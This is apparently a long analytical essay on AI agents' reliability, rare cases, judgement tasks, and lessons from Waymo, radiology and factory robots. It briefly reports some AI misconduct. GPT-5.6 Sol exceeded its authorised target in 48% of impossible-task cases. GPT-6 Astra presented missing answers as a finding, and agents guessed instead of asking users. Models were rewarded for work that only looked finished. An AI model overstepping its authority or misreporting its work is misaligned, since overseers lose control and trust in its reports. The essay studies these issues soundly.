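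How fast pass^k falls as k rises depends on how much the chance of success varies between tasks. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the inconsistent tasks, its average would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, its average would be the same, but its pass^8 would be only 0.4%. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could solve repeatedly. More attempts would not help with the third it never solved.

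Other models follow this pattern. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which models succeed four times out of four on half the tasks. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. At a ratio of 2.3 to 2.4, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed four times out of four on half of all 17-hour tasks.

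Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy depends on which aspect of reliability is measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The two horizons continued to grow at similar rates into 2026. On the revised tasks, the 80% horizon grew 19-fold in 14 months, from 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold. But METR warns against treating the two horizons as separate evidence, because both come from one curve with only two parameters.

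Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran 14 models on two sets of agent tasks, one of them tau-bench, and scored them on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This can be true even though the 80% horizon has kept pace, because that horizon gets longer whenever a model succeeds more often on short tasks, and it doesn't measure robustness, predictability or safety. The study dates from early 2026, so it can't show whether models released since then are better in these respects.

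### When the task changes halfway

Most tests also keep the environment fixed while the agent works. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) was built to be more demanding. It has 108 tasks that agents carry out on a computer, using ordinary desktop programs and copies of websites for services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, working out the right amount from messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. The instructions leave out an employee detail, which the agent has to find in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Nothing on the computer resolves one inconsistency, so the agent has to ask the user, who is simulated by another program.

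The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the test, where the median task takes a person two minutes.

Those two scores are another test of the constant failure rate. A success rate of 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies a half-life of about 8 minutes, and therefore almost no successes on tasks of 1.6 hours, but Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. METR's curve fits the two scores much better. Between them, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by 0.59, close to the 0.55 in METR's tests and the 0.63 in OpenAI's records. The agreement may be partly luck, since the new tasks are also harder in ways other than length, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

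Opus 4.8 fully completed about a fifth of the tasks, each of which has about 27 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently 94% of the time would complete the same share, but it would also earn about 94% of the points. Opus 4.8 earned far fewer, so its failures must have come in clusters. A single misunderstanding, such as overlooking the email that changes the claim, probably made it fail many checkpoints at once. That is worse for whoever has to repair the work than scattered small mistakes.

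The agents lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task and skipped the final check. Basic computer skills were not the main problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. They did worst when something important was not stated and they had to work it out from the records.

Newer models score higher on the test. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. These are more likely to be shares of points than of completed tasks, since GPT-5.5 completed only about 13% of tasks. If so, they would be a large gain over Opus 4.8's 54.8%, but they would not measure how often a model got the whole job right.

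### The arithmetic of rare cases

Test designers can include problems they foresee, such as an email that arrives at a bad moment, but much of the trouble at work comes from cases nobody foresaw. A simple model shows why these cases are so slow to disappear.

In a simple model of a job, the k-th most common kind of case has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. If a = 2, the most common kind makes up 61% of all cases, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The list of kinds is infinite, but the frequencies still add up to 100%.

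Now suppose a system has met N cases. It has probably seen every kind whose frequency is above roughly 1 ÷ N. Setting k^(−a) equal to 1 ÷ N puts the boundary at about the N^(1/a)-th kind. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer kinds gives the chance that the next case is of a kind the system has never seen:

chance of an unseen kind ∝ N^(−(a−1)/a)

For a = 2 this falls as one over the square root of N, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundredfold more experience. The result depends heavily on a:

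| a | Extra experience needed to make unseen kinds ten times rarer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 100-fold |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold |

If a clerk handles 1,000 invoices a month and a = 2, about 2.2% of invoices are still of an unfamiliar kind after the first month. Getting that down to 0.22% takes 100,000 invoices, or more than eight years. Software that learns from a hundred such firms at once would reach 0.22% in a month, but the pooled data only helps with cases that the firms share. One supplier's habit of billing deliveries in the wrong order, for example, may not appear at any other firm.

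The value of *a* for bookkeeping is unknown, since O*NET doesn't count the kinds of case within a task. The formula is better for explaining why progress on rare cases is slow than for calculating a date.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a system can handle only what it has seen before. A system that gets 90% of unfamiliar kinds right after 1,000 invoices makes as few errors on them as one that has seen 100,000 and can't generalise. But if that 90% never improves, errors still fall only with the square root of experience. Generalisation fully defeats the argument only when the unfamiliar cases are new combinations of familiar parts. Twenty yes-or-no features of an invoice, such as a foreign currency or a partial delivery, make over a million combinations. Someone who knows the rule for each feature can handle nearly all of them, as long as the rules don't interfere with one another.

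Language models have an advantage with rare cases because their training text describes many that they have never handled. A manual, for example, can cover a situation that comes up once in ten years. But new tax rules and new kinds of fraud keep creating unfamiliar cases, so the chance of meeting one may never fall below a certain level. A model that has seen a case once may also still handle it incorrectly the next time.

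### Asking for help

An agent that can't handle a rare case is still useful if it recognises the case and passes it to a person. Suppose the AI that got about 40 of the company's 1,000 invoices wrong can flag 80% of the ones it would get wrong, along with 5% of the ones it would get right. A clerk then checks about 80 invoices, and the other 920 go through with about 8 errors, an error rate of 0.9% instead of 4%.

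Under the constant-failure model, removing four fifths of the errors on short tasks without better judgement about when to ask would require a horizon five times as long. That is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the current pace. Better judgement could therefore allow unsupervised work on the remaining invoices sooner, without any gain in skill.

Some tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* contain conflicting records or missing evidence that only the simulated user can clear up. The user answers when asked, but the agents tended to guess instead. GPT-6 Astra did much the same in Epoch AI's trial when it presented missing answers as a finding.

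A more encouraging result from late 2026 comes from OpenAI's test of how its models respond to difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large drop in one of the most harmful responses to a task that a model can't do. But the test doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra tells the user that it is stuck, because a model can stay within its authorised target and still give a confident wrong answer.

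Rare cases also make an AI's flags hard to trust. A company testing whether an AI flags a kind of invoice that appears once in a thousand would need about 30,000 invoices to collect 30 examples. Until then, it has to rely on the AI's record with more common exceptions, which may be easier to recognise.

### Learning on the job

A clerk who is corrected after mishandling an unusual invoice will usually get the next one right. Someone who knows the job can also be much faster than an equally skilled newcomer, as METR's staff were on their own code.

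A model doesn't normally change as it works. If it keeps no record of corrections, the formula for rare cases stops applying because N no longer grows. The model will make the same mistakes on its hundred-thousandth invoice as on its first. New models arrive every few months, and each may handle more kinds of case than the last, but an update for all customers won't usually include corrections from a clerk at one firm.

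Scaffolds commonly work around this by saving notes and giving them to the model with the next task. This can work for a short list of rules, but two of the findings above suggest it gets harder as the list grows. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* lost track of constraints within a single task, and in Zhao's experiments, a slightly longer input made models worse at steps they could otherwise do. The problem may be smaller for larger models.

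It is hard to tell whether AI agents are getting better at learning on the job, because the main tests don't measure it. METR runs each task six times independently, and pass^k also counts separate attempts. This is sensible for measuring consistency, but because each attempt starts afresh, an agent that learned from every mistake would score the same as one that learned nothing. Measuring the difference would take a trial in which an agent works in one job for months and is corrected as a new employee would be, to see whether it repeats its mistakes less often.

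## New problems and problems without a checkable answer

An AI that doesn't remember a clerk's corrections could still handle an unfamiliar invoice if it could work out what to do on the spot. A case can be hard because the AI has seen nothing like it, or because nobody can quickly tell whether the answer is right. By late 2026 the best models were very good at new problems with checkable answers, including some that no person had solved. They did worse on tasks that require judgement, and there is little evidence about how quickly that is changing.

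### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player operates a mechanism whose parts lengthen, shorten and rotate. The games rely only on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, and people can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

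ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores an AI on each level by comparing the number of actions the AI took with the median for people who finished that level. An AI that gets through a level by trying everything therefore scores badly.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, called it the only test of general agent ability that AI had not yet mastered, as far as its authors knew. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. The scores below come from OpenAI, ARC Prize's report on Astra, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

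| Model | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Probably standard |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Probably standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Probably standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Probably standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

Astra's two scores differ because the two scaffolds retain different information during a game. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Neither scaffold gives the model any information about the rules.

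The adapter fairly tests what a customer could get from Astra, since it uses features OpenAI built for the model. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with older models, because nobody has reported how those models would do with their own adapters. Even that figure is twice Opus 5's score.

Astra seems to have struggled in the standard scaffold mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, even with extra reasoning switched off, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold. The adapter runs were also more than three times as fast. This suggests that better memory could make a model much more useful to employers without making it any better at solving problems.

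Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more trial and error than people even after it learned to finish the games. It calls the result a step change, but doesn't call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

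The result is hard to reconcile with the view in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that AI reasoning was still fundamentally limited by what the models' knowledge covered, because Astra had to discover each game's rules. But it may have been trained on similar games, since developers had known the format for six months. The paper that introduced the test warns that training data aimed at a test can inflate scores, as happened with earlier ARC tests.

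A game also lets the player experiment. A wrong move uses up only one action, and the player sees its effect immediately. A bookkeeper who doesn't understand an invoice can't try several payments to find out which is correct. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence about whether AI can learn unfamiliar software by experimenting in a safe copy than about whether it can handle a rare case correctly the first time.

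### A new result about prime numbers

Research mathematics provides problems that are new to everyone. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by only 2, but nobody has proved it. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186.

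This result didn't exist before Astra produced it, so AI doesn't only repeat solutions it has seen. But mathematicians had already chosen the question and agreed on what would count as progress, and a reader can check a proof line by line. Much professional work has neither a settled question nor an answer that can be checked this way. For example, a manager deciding which product to develop has to choose the question, and may not learn for years whether the choice was good.

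### METR's judgement tasks

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added judgement tasks to their measurements. In one, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the designs had evidently improved a lot. The report doesn't define the bar, but both findings can be true if a design can clear it without being good enough to use.

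METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to verifiable tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test.

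The philosophical task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5. LMCA gives a model a position and a critique of it, then compares the model's rating of the critique with ratings by people. It doesn't grade the model's conclusions, because questions such as whether people have free will have no answer to check them against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 951 critiques.

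One of the positions is that a moral duty can be derived from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and it is a poor one because the premise is only about what she believes. A better critique is that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim if some of them are about what people ought to do. It got between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the strength of the poor critique at 0.9.

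Models did worse than people on METR's version of this task, according to Newsroom America. But the human standard is uncertain. Cooper rated almost every critique in the 2025 dataset, so a high score partly means agreeing with one person. A model could also score well for the wrong reason, because the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

Two kinds of task are too few to establish a trend for judgement in general. They are also far from most employees' work, and a model that can't design a good AI evaluation may still be able to tell which of two customer complaints is more urgent. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

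### Why a quick reward matters

The usual explanation for the gap starts with reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program checks each attempt and gives it a score, called the reward. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method works best when the reward is accurate, quick and inexpensive to produce.

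Judgement tasks make all three difficult. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. If training required a million rated attempts at 10 minutes each, the rating would take one person about 83 working years. For some tasks, the wait for a result is a bigger problem than the rating work, since it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

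A model can also learn the wrong thing from an unreliable reward. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was too lenient with newer models, so a model trained on its judgments would get rewards for work that only looked finished.

Even in programming, automatic tests don't check everything that matters. In March, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. METR warns in its *Notes* that a naive reading of such scores can lead people to overestimate how useful agents are. Rewarding a model only for passing tests doesn't directly teach it whatever else the maintainers wanted.

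OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra only partly fit the idea that rewards are the whole explanation. If they were, scores should rise fastest where a program can mark the answers. The score did rise more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, from 37.3% to 57.9%, than on HealthBench Professional, a health test that another AI model grades, from 60.5% to 63.4%. But on DeepSWE, a programming test, it rose even less, from 72.7% to 74.1%. One pair of models can't settle the question, and equal gains in points on different tests need not mean equal progress.

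### Does skill carry over?

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, because verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and because skills from checkable tasks carry over to other work. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's two tasks fall under research taste and conceptual reasoning, so they may make AI's judgement as a whole look further behind than it is.

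The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores gives this view some support, because people judge the work. But the projects have clear briefs and visible results, which makes them easier to assess than a research plan. The improvement in METR's evaluation designs is more relevant, but the evidence for it is only two verbal ratings a year apart.

LMCA has evidence for both sides. Cooper and colleagues found that models with more general ability also rated philosophical arguments better, as we would expect if skill carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming did much to make that kind of reasoning effective, so the benefits of this training may not carry over as well as Todd expects. The models date from 2025, and a simple prompt may not have brought out their full ability. Some of the mistakes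 came from answering without much thought, and showing the model worked examples prevented some of them.

### Training a grader instead

Another way around the shortage of rewards is to train an AI grader on experts' ratings and use its scores as the reward. This requires far fewer human ratings than direct training would. At 10 minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the LMCA dataset would take about 243 hours, or six working weeks, and a grader could then score millions of attempts. The approach is therefore practical even if a good grader needs many times more ratings.

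It is less certain that such a grader would stay accurate as models improve, since the Remote Labor Index judge did not. A grader trained on LMCA might learn to favour long critiques in the researchers' style, and a model trained against it would then learn to write that way. Cooper and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by generating critiques on which their best AI graders disagreed and having people rate them. Repeating this as models improve should help, but experts would have to keep rating new critiques. Their experiments compared models' ratings with human ones but did not test whether training against a grader improves a model's own arguments.

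### How fast breadth would grow

Each of these answers leads to a different forecast for breadth. Suppose half the tasks in a job are checkable and half need judgement, and AI can do 80% of the checkable ones and 20% of the others to the expected standard, so its breadth is 50%. If AI never improves at the judgement tasks, breadth can't rise above 60%, even if AI learns to do every checkable task. If its progress on judgement tasks is two years behind its progress on checkable ones, it will do 80% of them in two years, and breadth will be between 80% and 90%.

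Forecasts based on the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's trend would then be a poor guide to the whole job in the first case and roughly two years too early in the second. Todd expects four more years of existing trends to bring superhuman ability at many hard-to-verify tasks, but thinks it could take as little as a year if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn. Nobody has made such a discovery yet, but a program can probably check whether a new learning method works, which would help AI find one.

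If progress depends on trained graders, the range of work AI can handle will probably grow one field at a time. The first fields would be those where experts agree on what good work looks like and can recognise it within minutes. Work such as choosing a company's strategy would come much later, because experts disagree about it and the results take years to appear.

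## Driverless cars, radiology and robots

Google started work on driverless cars in 2009, but the public couldn't ride in one without a human driver until 2020, and in late 2026 only a small part of the United States had the service. Driving should have been one of the easier jobs to automate, because experts agree on what good driving looks like and a passenger notices most mistakes within seconds. Radiologists and factory workers have also kept their jobs for years after AI produced impressive results in their fields. The reasons differ between these jobs, and only some apply to office work.

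### What people expected of driverless cars

In the 2010s, people in the industry mostly expected driverless cars within about five years.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: ordinary people will use them within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
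| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's president: most Lyft rides will be autonomous within five years | Almost none were |
| 2016 | Ford: a car without a steering wheel, in commercial ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford was funding, shut down in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,500 vehicles and over half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
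| 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

Brin's forecast was only about three years off, if service in a few Phoenix suburbs counts. The forecasts of scale were much less accurate. Half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of what Waymo and Jaguar had forecast. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the number it had once hoped to reach around 2022.

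Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver 14 years after the project began, and by June 2026 the total was 271 million.

Extending the trend from the fast years would have been wrong too. Waymo's weekly rides went from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 400,000. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Waymo announced 500,000 in late March, and in mid-November a spokesperson still said "over half a million". FutureSearch estimates that the true figure was probably between 550,000 and 700,000 by then, because the fleet and its mileage had kept growing. It considers Waymo's target of a million by the end of 2026 highly improbable.

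The fleet has grown more steadily. A recall in June 2024 covered 672 vehicles, and one in November 2026 covered 4,488. If both covered the whole fleet, it doubled about every ten and a half months. Reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would take a doubling about every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean adding about 3,500 vehicles in the last six weeks of the year.

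None of this yet shows that the service is profitable. Alphabet, which owns Waymo and Google, reports Waymo's results together with those of other ventures. Joshua Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, puts the combined division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $372 million and its operating loss at $2.05 billion.

### How Waymo limits and widens its area

A licensed driver can use any public road, but Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), within a service area it sets for each city. Bloomberg estimated that on September 1 these areas covered more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix, more than 860 in San Francisco and 130 in Dallas (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The estimated total for twelve areas was roughly 3,900 square kilometres, about the size of Rhode Island.

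Waymo opens its service in a new city in stages, according to its blog. First, the cars drive themselves with an employee behind the wheel. Next, they drive with nobody at the wheel but carry only employees. Waymo then invites people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to anyone with the app. In Dallas, the waiting-list stage lasted from February to August 2026 and included nearly 150,000 riders. Waymo adds freeway driving even later, after a separate round of driverless testing.

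These steps took Waymo years in Phoenix but have become quicker. On July 8, 2026, the company was still preparing to remove the employee from behind the wheel in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By September 1 it had opened a commercial service in all three. By late October it was operating in 15 US cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February, and it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The time AI needs to become good enough in its first location is therefore a poor guide to the time it needs in its tenth.

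Some deployment dates also depend on regulators. California's Public Utilities Commission did not approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until mid-August, and Waymo said the rollout would be gradual.

### How often the cars need help

When a driverless car meets a situation it can't resolve, it can ask a remote employee, who answers questions or suggests a path, but the software still does the driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles. That is one stop every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

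About 48% of those miles had no rider aboard. If stops that need remote help are equally common with and without a passenger, the average passenger trip of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of including one.

The commission's data, as Hubbard reports them, don't give the length of a stop. If each stop took an employee two minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, the remote staff would spend about 5,400 hours helping with 2.2 million hours of driving, or one hour for about every 400. Waymo would need more staff than that ratio suggests, because somebody has to be available at all hours, but far fewer than a taxi company needs drivers.

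The flat rate is mildly disappointing because the cars did not get noticeably better at managing alone in those six months. But Waymo may have been adding harder roads, which would hide an improvement.

### The safety record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five areas, using 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
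|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In absolute numbers, the first row means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo does the calculation itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes enough information for others to repeat the work. It also adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

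The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, so they can't show whether Waymo is safer there. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's record also reflects everything the company does to keep its cars out of trouble, including the maps, the boundaries and the remote staff, as well as the software's driving.

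Still, the gap between 3 and 58 is far too large to be due to chance, and small flaws in the comparison wouldn't remove it. Waymo has passed the human standard on ordinary city streets inside its service areas.

### A repair that didn't hold

Freeway construction has been much harder. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes several failures that spring. On April 11 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more such events occurred. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could make the cars more aware of closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

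Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also made remote staff better able to help a car that got into a construction zone. Waymo rolled out the update to every driverless car in its fleet between June 16 and June 29. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, although Hubbard dates the return to the end of July.

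Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes from October 1 to November 6 and three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt. One car also tried to get around a rolling roadblock set up by the highway patrol. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) cites a state spokesperson who said the incidents came after "corrective actions" for the ones in May. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country. It had been offering freeway rides in only five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). At the end of November, more than seven months after the first event in Phoenix, it was still working on a lasting repair.

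Earlier recalls followed a similar process for other rare cases (Rivers; NHTSA, 2024; NHTSA, 2025; recall notice *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026).

| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Poles and similar objects | 672 | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where the cars drive |
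| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No freeways, then new software |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeways |
| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | New software |

Waymo had updated its cars before it filed the recalls for poles, chains, gates and hand signals. Fixes for floods and closed lanes took longer. One possible reason is that a closure can be marked by a sign, a row of cones or a line of police cars driving slowly, so software that recognises one may miss another. The arithmetic of rare cases would predict this slow progress, but six recalls are too few to test it.

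The events of May 18 also show a disadvantage of copied software. A tired driver who misreads a row of cones puts only one car in the wrong lane, but seven Waymo cars made the same mistake that day because they all ran the same program.

### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

Waymo has taken over the driver's whole task within its service areas. In radiology, AI became good at one part of the job, and the profession grew.

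In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Nine years later, in 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025).

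Plenty of radiology software was available. Mousa counts more than 700 AI models for radiology that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale, about three quarters of all its clearances for medical AI. Some of the underlying results were very good. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues at Google reported a system that outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. Hinton's five-year forecast was not absurd as a forecast about reading particular kinds of image.

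However, many systems did worse in a new hospital. In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested a model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, and 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was about 30 times as common in X-rays from one training source as in those from the other, and a neural network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly. A model could therefore do well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. In a 2022 review by Yu and colleagues, 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, 21 of them by a wide margin.

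That is a technical limit, and newer models with broader training may have reduced it. The other obstacles would remain even if the software read every scan perfectly.

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on other work, such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and talking to patients. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same caseload would still take 64% of their current time, so the same staff could handle at most 1.56 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.64).

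Demand for scans can grow enough to offset a gain of that size. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists worked faster and doctors ordered more scans. If the number of cases rose by 56%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before, even with flawless AI.

The FDA has cleared most of these tools only to assist a doctor, so a hospital that let them report alone would exceed the clearance. Mousa adds that some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. A hospital saves much less by using AI if it still has to pay a radiologist to check each scan.

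The obstacles were all present at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. According to a New York Times article by Steve Lohr in May 2025, the Mayo Clinic's radiology department had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400 radiologists, while using AI extensively. This suggests that demand and the rest of the job mattered a great deal, since a hospital that merely distrusted the software would not have used it so widely. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

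### Robots in factories and warehouses

General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage than driverless cars or radiology software. Factories have routinely used industrial robots for decades, and they installed about 542,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But each is set up for a narrow job, such as welding the same seam over and over. A general-purpose robot would have to switch between jobs as a person does.

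In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that means 96% of parts, and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 25 minutes. A worker would have to step in each time unless the robot could detect and correct its own failures. That may be acceptable if one worker looks after ten robots, but not if a dropped part stops the line.

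The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a more open-ended test in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be about ten points higher or lower. It is striking that a general-purpose language model can do this at all, but a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines, such as worn grippers and slippery packaging.

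Some humanoid robots already do paid work in restricted conditions. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 and passed 100,000 in late 2025. It worked in an area closed off from people, much as Waymo's cars are limited to a service area. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The company aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and tracked how often a person had to step in. At about 72 parts an hour, 99% accuracy would still leave about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift.

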